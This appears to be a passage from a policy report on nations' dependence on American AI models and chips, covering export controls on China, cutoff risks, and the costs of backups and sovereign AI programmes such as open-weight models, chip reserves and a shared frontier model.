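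That same autumn, the Dutch government froze the assets of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes basic chips, because it was moving production know-how to China. Beijing blocked exports of Nexperia chips that had gone to China for packaging, and European carmakers panicked. On 1 November the White House announced, as part of its own deal with Beijing, that China would let shipments resume, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes*. The Dutch government suspended its intervention later that month, which Bruegel attributes to the panic. The Netherlands had given in over basic chips that its neighbours' car factories needed straight away, despite its monopoly on the world's most advanced chipmaking machines.

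Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, warns that a country may be able to threaten or use this kind of leverage only once, because providers will then find other suppliers. China used its minerals as leverage four times in a little over two years, so that limit is too strict for assets that take many years to replace. It may be about right for a country whose main asset is cheap electricity or local data.

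### Tariffs, troops and divided allies

China could accept a trade war with the United States, but most countries that buy American AI are allies and much easier to threaten. Brookings expects that Washington would respond to an independent coalition with conditions on chip licences, stricter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security ties. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj concludes that the Netherlands is "outgunned" once finance, cloud computing and American military protection are counted, whatever its advantage in lithography.

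Such threats have limits. Early in 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on the Netherlands and other countries that opposed his plan to annex Greenland, then backed away, as Bond University notes. Tariffs raise prices for Americans, and withdrawing troops would weaken the United States as well as its ally. Washington may therefore be unwilling to carry out such threats over a dispute about AI access, but an ally that relied on this would be taking a large risk.

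Allies could reduce the risk by acting together. Writing in *The Economist* after the June cutoff, Judith Dada proposed a coalition that would combine Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj thinks the coalition's members could withstand American escalation better together than alone.

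A group of dependent countries would find it hard to bargain together because members would have to accept losses for each other. If Washington cut off Italy's access to AI, South Korea would have to stop selling memory chips, losing income and risking its alliance with the United States, even though its own access was secure. The United States could offer Seoul guaranteed access if it stayed out. Stanford FSI likewise expects Washington to use separate deals to block a rival group.

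There are signs of this already. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says recipients can't combine Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. The letter may never have been sent. Its immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of allies.

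European countries would struggle to act together even without American interference. Export controls remain a national power, so the EU can't order ASML to stop exports. European governments also compete over who will host the computing power and whose national champion will lead. Japan and South Korea have unresolved worries about sharing technology. When allies faced a common cutoff in June, they asked to become trusted partners, and there is no sign that they threatened anything in return.

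### Agreeing terms early

Leicht thinks countries should negotiate access to AI before they are desperate for it. Most now get foreign AI through ordinary subscriptions, online access or open-weight models. He considers none of these reliable enough for an important input, partly because young companies keep changing their prices and products. He wants governments to sign long-term agreements with the main developers, covering the government's own use and the terms on which local businesses can buy access.

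He separates three risks that such agreements should address:

- **Higher prices.** The provider raises its charges or holds back its best version. Buyers can protect themselves by making sure they can switch.
- **Shortages.** The provider moves scarce computing power to customers it cares about more. Contracts with several providers, running in different countries, make this less damaging.
- **A complete cutoff.** Leicht says that no importer can fully avoid this risk at a bearable cost, though it can protect its most sensitive services and keep a weaker model in reserve.

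The equal-split rule supports his case for acting early. If talks failed, a country that has barely adopted AI might lose only 10, while the supplier might lose 20 in future sales. The country could then expect a concession worth 5 from the supplier. Once its hospitals and banks have rebuilt their systems around the supplier's models, the country might lose 100 and would have to concede 40 to keep the same service. Liu and Yang's model is similar because firms commit their money before a dispute begins and can't change their plans once it has.

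A contract with an AI developer doesn't bind the developer's government. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos days before the US government took that access away. An agreement between governments might offer more protection, though Leicht's closest example, a technology deal between Britain and the United States, has stalled.

A Stanford FSI memo finds that many countries don't currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner. They would want an American promise of access to be backed by something Washington would lose if it broke the promise. According to the memo, India might offer its data and Brazil its energy, but it is unclear what countries without such assets could offer.

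## Does using the leverage wear it out?

A country that has been cut off from a supplier once has good reason to find another before it happens again. If it succeeds, the government that ordered the cutoff will have less leverage over it. Economists have worked out when this should happen, and American controls on AI chip sales to China, which began in 2022, are the longest test of it in AI so far.

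### Insurance against a cutoff

Suppose losing foreign AI would cost a country $10 billion a year. The country could spend $1 billion a year on a backup, such as its own chips and staff who can run open-weight models on them, which would reduce the loss by $6 billion, to $4 billion. The backup is worth paying for only if the chance of a cutoff in a given year is above one in six. A government that puts the chance at 5 percent won't pay for it. If a week-long cutoff then raises the government's estimate to 25 percent, it will, and the supplier can then demand at most $4 billion a year instead of $10 billion.

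In their 2025 paper, Clayton and colleagues sketch a similar stage, in which firms decide what to produce before anyone makes a threat. Firms that expect threats of a cutoff move some production home. Expecting an offer of something extra, such as aid, changes their plans much less, because refusing it would leave them no worse off.

After invading Crimea in 2014, Russia prepared in this way by developing its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect, though Russia's oil sales to China and India must have helped too.

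One country's preparations can also weaken the supplier's leverage over others. A payment system is more useful to each bank when more banks use it, so each country that leaves gives the others more reason to leave. A government deciding whether to leave considers its own gain in security but not the loss to the countries that stay. According to Clayton and colleagues, the result is inefficient fragmentation, and in the worst case every country ends up poorer, including the dominant one.

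Unlike a payment system, an AI model is just as useful to a hospital if no other hospital uses it. But models have high fixed costs. If 40 percent of a model's customers leave, each of the rest must pay two thirds more towards its training, so some of them will leave too. A chip also becomes less useful as customers leave, because programmers prefer to write software for the chips that most other people use. Neither effect matters much while AI companies have more customers than they have the computing power to serve, because new customers will quickly replace any who leave.

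Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant country can gain by binding itself not to coerce others. It forgoes some concessions it could have extracted, but other countries then have less reason to spend money on escaping its influence. They see the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization partly as examples of this, in which the United States accepted common rules and so made other countries more willing to depend on it.

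The promise works only if it is hard to break, so a friendly speech is not enough. The theory also assumes that the dominant country plans patiently, which actual governments may not do. An official who will leave office in three years can benefit from a concession now, while a successor deals with the loss of customers.

### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022 the United States tightened its controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It later extended the controls to other countries from which chips might reach Chinese buyers.

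In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of global rules that Woodward and Rogoyski describe as having three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to chips, countries under an American arms embargo got almost none, and everyone else faced a cap on how much computing power they could import. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about the same threshold that China's commerce ministry chose for its draft rules in 2026.

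Some allies found themselves in the middle tier and objected. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Many accounts say that it rescinded the rule then, but it had only announced that it would not enforce it. The formal rescission came in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

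In theory, the framework could have either preserved the leverage or worn it out. The published rule gave eighteen countries something like a promise of supply, but most of the others saw from it how easily Washington could ration their supply. Washington dropped it too soon for anyone to see which effect was stronger.

Policy towards China changed direction several times. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. In December Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Commerce Department followed in January 2026 with a policy of reviewing applications one by one, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, among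 them:

- **Quantity:** shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received.
- **Testing:** an independent laboratory in the United States had to check the chips.
- **Tax:** H200s that entered the United States on their way to China faced a 25 percent tariff.

The arguments for selling resembled the theory's argument for restraint. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

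But by then the Chinese government didn't want many of the chips. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). By November about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

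Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 product family in the quarter ended 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The best evidence that the leverage has worn down is that Beijing kept out most of the chips the United States was willing to sell. Chinese companies needed more computing power, but their government wanted them to depend less on American technology. The government made the decision for them because a company that buys an H200 gets a better chip today and has little reason to worry about the country's dependence.

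There may be other explanations. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and the United States never approved sales of the generation in between, Blackwell, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Chinese officials may have been holding out for a better chip. They may also have wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, a goal they could have had even without US restrictions.

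Chinese companies had also been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which the existing rules didn't clearly forbid. The day before Kress spoke, the United States closed this route with a new rule. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

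The rule also affects chips that buyers already own. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a data centre above the limit must get a licence within 90 days to keep serving Chinese customers. The chips will still run without one, but their owner may break American law by renting them to those customers.

The restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips is open to the same legal doubts as the order that suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

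### How Chinese companies responded

*Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence about companies' reactions. It draws on a search of earnings calls and analysts' reports, including calls by companies listed in mainland China. A language model flagged every document that mentioned a policy such as a tariff or an export control, then answered about 55 questions on each one, such as which government was applying the pressure, which products it was restricting, and whether the company was changing its prices, suppliers or research.

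Companies under tariffs mostly changed their prices, while companies under export controls were much more likely to report investing in research and development. Chinese technology firms said the American controls had hurt them and that they were buying some chips from South Korea and other Asian countries instead. They also said they were spending more at home to develop replacements for what they could no longer buy.

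Maggiori (2026), one of the economists, gives an update in *Geoeconomic Pressure* that covers more than 1.2 million observations and sorts the Chinese firms by why they do research. Some are trying to build the blocked technology, some are redesigning their products to avoid it, and some hope to sell to Chinese customers who have lost a foreign supplier. This last group can gain from the controls, so American policy has given some Chinese companies an interest in keeping American chips out.

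The study also finds that the United States tends to control inputs that the target spends a lot on and has only poor substitutes for. The extra research therefore goes into replacing the inputs that give the United States the most leverage over China.

An executive whose government wants more domestic technology has a reason to announce a research programme. The economists tested several language models and question wordings, and found errors about as large as those in good surveys. But even a perfect reading of the transcripts wouldn't show how much firms spent or whether the research succeeded. Jesse Schreger, another of the economists, told Columbia Business School that export controls "spark costly innovation". The cost matters because firms that have to reinvent a chip they used to buy have less money for everything else.

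China's progress in chips is harder to judge. Huawei overtook Nvidia in China in 2025 partly because Nvidia was selling less, and a larger share of a market short of chips can still be a small number of chips. The controls must be one reason Chinese companies owned only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Beijing has since added to the shortage by leaving 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, 60 times as many as each of several leading companies had managed to import.

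The controls may have had their largest unintended effect on AI models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) compares Chinese and American software developers before and after major control announcements. After the announcements, Chinese developers increased their activity on open-source language models substantially more than American developers did. Chinese open models then spread widely among developers in other countries.

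The comparison with Americans shows that a worldwide surge of interest in open models can't be the whole explanation. Other causes specific to China could still explain the change, since the government there already favoured open-source AI before the controls became severe. If the chip controls did contribute, they weakened American leverage in a second way, by reducing it over countries they were never meant to put pressure on. A Brazilian or Indian company cut off from an American model can now download a Chinese one.

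### Satellites and encryption

The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe nonetheless built its own system, Galileo. China developed another, BeiDou, and Russia restored its older GLONASS network. Woodward and Rogoyski put the total bill for the three in the tens of billions of dollars, and conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to make even allies duplicate GPS.

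This slightly overstates how much the possibility of denial mattered. Russia and China would have wanted military navigation outside American control under almost any circumstances, and European governments also hoped to create jobs and a space industry. Still, Europe is the most relevant case for today's buyers of American AI, because it had been allied with Washington for half a century and decided that the alliance wasn't a sufficient guarantee.

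A rented AI model resembles GPS because one country can switch off a service used worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even less believable than those about GPS, because they come from private companies that answer to shareholders and must obey their own government. But AI is much harder to keep up with than navigation. Once Galileo was in orbit, it did roughly the same job as GPS, and a phone could use both. If a country takes ten years to match today's best AI model, its model will be ten years out of date by then.

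American controls on encryption failed for a different reason. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, so that adversaries couldn't protect their messages from American intelligence. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared free software that used them, and American companies lobbied against rules that cost them sales. The government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

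Downloadable models spread in much the same way as encryption software, but the largest ones are harder to run. An encryption program downloaded in 1995 ran on any office computer, while the largest models need racks of specialised chips. Kimi K3, for example, needs the equivalent of about 20 Nvidia H200s.

| | Can the supplier switch it off? | Can users copy it? | What does a substitute take? |
|---|---|---|---|
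| GPS | Yes | No | Many years and billions of dollars |
| Encryption in the 1990s | No | Yes | Very little |
| Rented frontier model | Yes | Only partly, by training on its answers | Months, for a somewhat weaker model |
| Published model weights | No | Yes | Already in the user's hands, but needs chips |
| AI chips | Not usually, once installed | No | Many years and billions of dollars |

Chips are therefore a better basis for lasting leverage than the history of either older technology suggests. A chip factory can't be copied and sent over the internet the way software can. GPS shows that determined governments will eventually pay for a substitute, but Galileo didn't begin offering services until 2016, sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal.

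### Denying a rival or bargaining with it

A government may restrict an export to win a concession, which is coercion, or to keep a rival from having the product, which is denial. The encryption controls were denial, because no concession would have persuaded the United States to sell its adversaries unbreakable codes.

The 2022 chip controls were also mainly a form of denial. BIS (2026) describes the new remote-access rule as a way to stop people evading existing restrictions, and mentions nothing China could do to have it lifted. A Chinese spokesman nonetheless called it "typical economic coercion", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026).

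The US rule on chip exports forces data centres everywhere to choose between American chips and large Chinese customers. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, from which the United States thinks chips are likely to be diverted to China. If a government tolerates evasion, Washington may impose import restrictions or blacklist companies. So the rule denies chips to China and also uses the threat of losing them to get other countries to police their own data centres.

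There are signs that this kind of pressure works. Nvidia had already told data-centre operators in Asia that more than half of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*. Days before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. He may have been anticipating American demands, or Malaysia may have wanted the information for its own reasons.

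Denying supply unconditionally wears out leverage faster than withholding it to force a concession, at least over the target country. A country that can recover its supply by making a concession has to weigh that concession against the cost of finding a substitute. If nothing it does will restore the supply, it might as well start building a substitute. The supplier also loses its threat. Once the United States had refused to sell Blackwell chips to China, it couldn't win concessions by threatening to refuse.

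The United States could still offer to sell Blackwell chips to China. In an interview the week he met Xi in November 2026, Trump suggested that it might allow sales in two or three years, once the chips were no longer the most advanced. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* also quotes an analyst who thinks Republican losses in the midterm elections have reduced Trump's ability to keep such promises. Chinese buyers have already seen Washington block and then permit the H20, so they have little reason to plan around possible Blackwell sales in 2029.

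Wearing out the leverage is also a less serious concern when the aim is denial. Controls meant to keep China's military and AI companies behind for several years can succeed even if China eventually makes good chips of its own. They fail only if China catches up sooner than it would have by continuing to buy American chips, or if the delay turns out not to matter.

### When a few years are enough

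Four years after the first controls, Chinese companies still want American chips very badly. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China were running at less than $10 billion a year just before they stopped. If Jefferies is even roughly right, Chinese companies were getting far more American computing power from data centres abroad than from direct sales, though some of those data centres also serve other customers. Chinese companies wouldn't rent on that scale if they had good enough chips at home.

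For now, the United States can also enforce the controls at little cost to Nvidia. Kress said that the rule wouldn't reduce the company's total revenue, because so many other customers are waiting for its newest chips. This undermines the argument for restraint, which assumes that a supplier loses revenue when buyers leave. That argument would apply again if the chip shortage ended and Nvidia had to compete for customers with Huawei, which would by then have spent several years selling to a protected market.

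China can make the controls harder to maintain by retaliating. It threatened countermeasures the day after the rule appeared, and it has won concessions before by restricting minerals. Retaliation could end the controls early, but that would not mean the leverage had worn out from use.

Whether five years of leverage is enough depends on what happens in those years. Suppose a government could gain $10 billion a year by pressing other countries hard, but only for five years, because by then they would have replaced its products. If it made only mild demands worth $2 billion a year, it would need 25 years to collect the same $50 billion. A government would have some reason to choose restraint if it expected the next 25 years to resemble the last 25, but if it expected AI to transform the economy or the military balance within ten years, it would press hard now and worry much less about gains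 decades away.

Such a government might overestimate how long it has. A rival with a tenth of the market can remove about half of a dominant supplier's leverage, so the decline starts well before buyers have fully replaced that supplier. The American lead might also be shorter than the government expects, or AI might advance more slowly. The government would then have given its customers a reason to leave, and its advantage would have ended before becoming decisive.

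A government can withhold models overnight, but that threat probably wears out much faster than a threat to withhold chips. A ministry alarmed by the June 2026 suspension could move much of its work to an open-weight model within months, if it had somewhere to run it. Chips take much longer to replace, partly because ASML still has no rival.

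## Which ways of reducing dependence work, and at what cost?

A country can reduce a supplier's leverage by improving what it would still have after a cutoff. A second supplier, a downloaded model, spare chips and a national AI laboratory can all help, at costs ranging from almost nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars. A government choosing among them should compare how much each would reduce its losses for every dollar spent, and in which kinds of cutoff.

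A hospital that runs a downloaded model on American chips is protected if a provider cuts off access to its models, but not if chip sales or software updates stop for a long time.

### What governments have bought so far

Governments call most of this spending sovereign AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts projects in which a government puts substantial public money into domestic computing power, models or data and explicitly links them to national strategic interests. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 such projects across 67 countries and the European Union by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes the United States and China.

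The total is a poor measure of how well protected these countries are, since 40 percent of them have only one project. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two thirds. These sums include planned spending that may never happen. More than three fifths of the projects name a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company.

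The often repeated figure that 92 percent of sovereign models used Nvidia chips comes from the market research firm Counterpoint, which announced it in August in *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research's Sovereign AI LLM Index* (Einstein, 2026). It is part of a larger study of more than 80 countries, the *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (Counterpoint Research, 2026). According to *NVIDIA Dominates the Sovereign AI Infrastructure Market as Well* (Han, 2026), Nvidia had a 92.4 percent share of about 170 language models from 55 countries, AMD had 4.1 percent and Cerebras had 1.7 percent. All three companies are American, so the US share was about 98 percent.

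That number gives tiny and large models equal weight, and it includes only models that have already been trained. Nobody can switch off a finished model by refusing to sell more of the chips used to train it. The dependence matters when a country wants to train its next model or needs to replace the chips that run its current one.

Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) studied the AI sovereignty products sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Their brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, concludes that these products "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence on these companies". For example, Nvidia sells complete data centres that it calls AI factories, and the brief reports them in 25 countries. The buyer gains control over the building and the data, but might have to rewrite much of its software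 to switch to another company's chips later.

The conclusion applies to commercial products, so it doesn't cover every national programme. HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The brief's main finding contradicts their advertising, but its advice that governments accept some dependence on American providers serves the companies' interests.

### Second suppliers and promises

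Keeping a second supplier is the cheapest protection. A company connects its software to two models and tests both regularly, which takes some staff time. It can then keep operating if one provider raises its prices, breaks down or runs into legal trouble. During the June 2026 suspension, most users of Anthropic's Fable could switch to another American model.

A country that uses a second AI supplier as a hedge needs one under a different government from the first, and preferably in a different company's data centres. Two American suppliers are little help if the US government restricts all American models. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists this kind of hedging as one of four strategies. The other three are specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower and sharing capabilities with other countries.

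Contracts also cost little, but they bind the company, not the government that can order it to suspend service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues treat such promises as an admission that American law still reaches those services. A lawsuit can take months, whereas Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours. The company may also change its mind, as OpenAI did when it shelved Stargate UK, a data-centre project that was part of Britain's plans for sovereign AI.

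A promise from the supplier's government is worth more, but it can require larger concessions. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Emirates secured its AI partnership with the United States by accepting American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. In effect, the Emirates made in advance the sort of concessions that a government with leverage would demand.

American cloud companies also sell "sovereign" versions of their services. In the simplest, the American company still runs everything, but the customer can hold the encryption keys. In another, a local firm operates the American company's technology. For example, S3NS, which is majority-owned by the French company Thales, operates Google's. Both versions are better at stopping foreign authorities from reading data than at keeping the service running. A third version works without a connection to the provider's network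 and is used mostly by armed forces and critical infrastructure. It is the only one designed to keep working after a cutoff, though it would no longer receive updates.

### A model on the country's own machines

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run open-weight models for its government and critical services, in data centres it controls, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would add less than $10 million, and employing people to test and operate the systems would cost tens of millions a year. They give these figures as orders of magnitude.

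In their figures for large clusters, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 each. At those prices, $100 million would buy 2,000 to 3,300 chips. Kimi K3 needs about 20 chips per copy, so the country could run at most 100 to 165 copies. That might be enough to keep ministries and hospitals running, but not to serve a whole economy.

This option protects against a model cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store lawfully obtained weights and keep the machines to run them, because the United States or China might restrict downloads later. The backup would fall further behind if American and Chinese developers stopped publishing weights.

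New open weights could come from other countries. South Korea's SK Telecom published A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model, after training it for about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, the computing power cost at most about $8 million, excluding staff, data and earlier experiments. SemiAnalysis describes the government programme behind the model as a tournament. Fifteen groups entered and five won support. Every six months the government eliminates the losers and gives their resources to the remaining groups, which limits how much it can waste on a bad choice.

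Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones, according to Brookings. But a weaker model can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained from scratch in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model translated them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

### Chips in reserve

Holding spare chips protects against a halt in deliveries. Suppose a country runs 10,000 chips and replaces a quarter of them each year. If deliveries stopped, it would have three quarters of its computing power left after a year and half after two. A reserve of 2,500 chips would delay that decline by a year. At $40,000 each, it would cost $100 million. (The country could also run its old chips for longer, at the price of more breakdowns and higher electricity bills.)

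Brookings suggests that countries buy chip reserves together, but stored chips lose value quickly because newer ones soon do the same work for less. If the cost of that work falls by 30 percent a year, a $100 million reserve loses $30 million in the first year. Countries would do better to install the extra chips, use them for research or other work that can wait, and reassign them in an emergency.

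The owner of a reserve still needs repairs and security updates, and under the November 2026 rule American law can limit which customers the owner serves. Brookings also recommends supporting chipmakers such as Japan's Rapidus, and domestic chips that can run models but aren't powerful enough to train the largest ones. These could eventually reduce the dependence itself, but a reserve would have to cover the years before they were ready.

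### Half a trillion dollars for a frontier model

In his interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Anton Leicht roughly estimated that it would cost Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model together, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Their combined GDP is roughly $35 trillion, so the project would cost less than 0.4 percent of it a year.

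Leicht guesses that the project would need 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, these would cost between $90 billion and $220 billion, depending on how much of the surrounding data centre is included. That would leave more than half the budget for electricity, staff, replacement chips and other costs. Five American companies may invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, which exceeds the project's total budget, although much of their spending is for serving customers.

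The project would be most exposed to US pressure while it was under way, because its engineers would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents (AI systems that write software). The US government could withhold both, and Leicht doubts that officials who found Fable too dangerous for the open market would sell Europeans the chips to build their own version. He also thinks no treasury would currently pay for a project with no clear customers, and he expects it won't happen.

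If it succeeded, it would protect its members from losing access to every new version for years, a risk the cheaper options leave open. Leicht regards all the alternatives as bets that open models will keep up, or that the best model won't matter much. The members would still have to protect themselves from each other. If the model ran only in France, a French government could withhold it from Japan, so each country would need its own copy of the weights and the chips to run it.

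While good open-weight models remain available, most of the $500 billion would buy an improvement of a few months over them. If they stopped appearing, a coalition could save a great deal by accepting a model that is a year behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of a frontier training run has grown by 2.4 to 3.5 times a year, while better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. These rates imply that a training run to match last year's frontier costs between a seventh and a tenth as much as one to match this year's. Staff and experiments would cost extra.

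Brookings proposes a different kind of coalition, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share large training runs, computing power and testing while each kept control of its own products. They would concentrate on systems such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers may care more about who controls the software than about its price. Even this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national programmes can plausibly provide tens of billions now. The proposed starting point is Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

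| Option | Rough cost | What it protects against | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier under another government | Staff time and testing | A cutoff by one company or country | A shortage if many buyers switch at once |
| Contract with a provider | Legal costs | Price rises and some company decisions | An order from the provider's government |
| Open-weight models on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for essential services | Loss of rented models | A halt in chips, updates or new weights |
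| Reserve of chips | $30,000 to $50,000 per chip | A temporary halt in chip deliveries | Ageing chips and missing updates |
| Shared frontier model | About $500 billion over four years | Loss of models and of newer versions | Dependence on foreign chips, and retaliation during construction |

### Europe's package and its bill

The European Commission announced its European Technological Sovereignty Package in June 2026, the month of the Anthropic cutoff. CIO Dive describes the package as an attempt to reduce reliance on American technology companies. The package's stated aim is to increase Europe's own production of advanced chips, AI models and cloud services. The Commission's draft law on public purchases of cloud and AI services also dates from that month.

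A Commission proposal becomes law only when the European Parliament and the member governments agree, which often takes more than a year, so any new legislation in the package is unlikely to take effect by the end of 2026.

An older programme has got further. On 30 July the Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. The EU and its members would contribute up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion. In February 2025 the Commission had spoken of €20 billion for the same purpose, so Brookings concludes that the public commitment has shrunk. If each site had 100,000 chips, as in earlier plans, all seven together would have 700,000, compared with about 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single American site.

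Sovereignty in cloud computing and AI could cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years, according to GZERO Media. It attributes the figure to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, but doesn't explain what the figure includes. The estimate can't be compared directly with Leicht's $500 billion, because it covers cloud services and a longer period. It comes to about €50 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of the EU's GDP. The €30 billion for the gigafactories would cover about 6 percent of the ten-year total.

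### How much backup is enough?

A small backup can remove a large part of the loss. In the earlier rough example, Europe spent €100 billion a year on AI, about 0.5 percent of its economy's costs, and the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else was 0.5. The table shows how much Europe would lose if a cutoff left it with only part of its usual AI use.

| AI use that continues | Loss of output | Loss if the shortage lasts a year |
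|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | €780 billion |
| 20% | 2.0% | €350 billion |
| 30% | 1.2% | €210 billion |
| 50% | 0.5% | €90 billion |

Raising capacity from 10 to 20 percent would save about €420 billion in a year-long shortage. If the extra capacity cost €10 billion a year, the price of that much AI in the example, it would be worth having as long as the chance of such a shortage in any year was above about one in 40. Going from 50 to 60 percent would cost the same but save only about €30 billion, so the chance would have to be above one in three.

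At CEPA's estimate, the programme looks expensive by this measure. Once a cheaper backup had reduced the possible loss to €90 billion, spending another €50 billion a year to eliminate the rest would pay for itself only if a year-long cutoff was more likely than not in any given year. This treats the programme purely as insurance, but Europe would also get services that it now buys from abroad, so the true extra cost is lower. The case for a larger programme would be much stronger if AI grew from 0.5 to 5 percent of the economy's costs.

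The amounts in the table depend on a guessed elasticity, and a real shortage would probably ease within months as suppliers added capacity. The finding of diminishing returns is more reliable, because users would prioritize their most urgent work.

A backup model reduces dependence only if it is good enough for the most important work. A hospital gains nothing from a model its doctors don't trust, and it gains little in the first weeks of a cutoff from one its engineers have never connected to its systems.

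### The price of buying local

Critics think governments are getting too little for their money. Quartz argues that Amazon and Microsoft can provide the same computing capacity faster and more cheaply than a government starting from scratch, partly because they have more bargaining power with Nvidia. Industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States, which makes every chip more expensive to run there.

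Local products may also be worse. If European users spent €100 billion a year on AI and a rule made them all switch to products that were a tenth less useful, they would lose about €10 billion a year, even if no cutoff ever happened. Some would delay using AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Tony Blair Institute's view that countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use available AI, rather than by failing to build it.

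Advocates reply that a cheap foreign service is worth nothing once it stops. According to udn, Courtney Lang, of a technology industry association, told the Wall Street Journal that local capabilities and alternative suppliers give countries a choice if service is interrupted. Brookings adds that local suppliers need steady customers to get financing and improve their products, and that governments can provide this demand through public purchasing.

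The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) suggests finding the weak points first, with help from people who know the industry. It argues that most parts of the AI stack have some alternative, though preparing to use the alternatives may take more planning than governments are doing now. It also recommends strict competition policy, so that new domestic companies can enter markets that a few large firms dominate.

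The critics' objections are strongest against forcing everyone to use a local product. A government could instead let people use the best model they can get and send a tenth of the work to the local backup. If the backup were a tenth less useful, this would cost about €1 billion a year on €100 billion of spending. It would also give the local supplier some income and show which tasks its model can't yet do.
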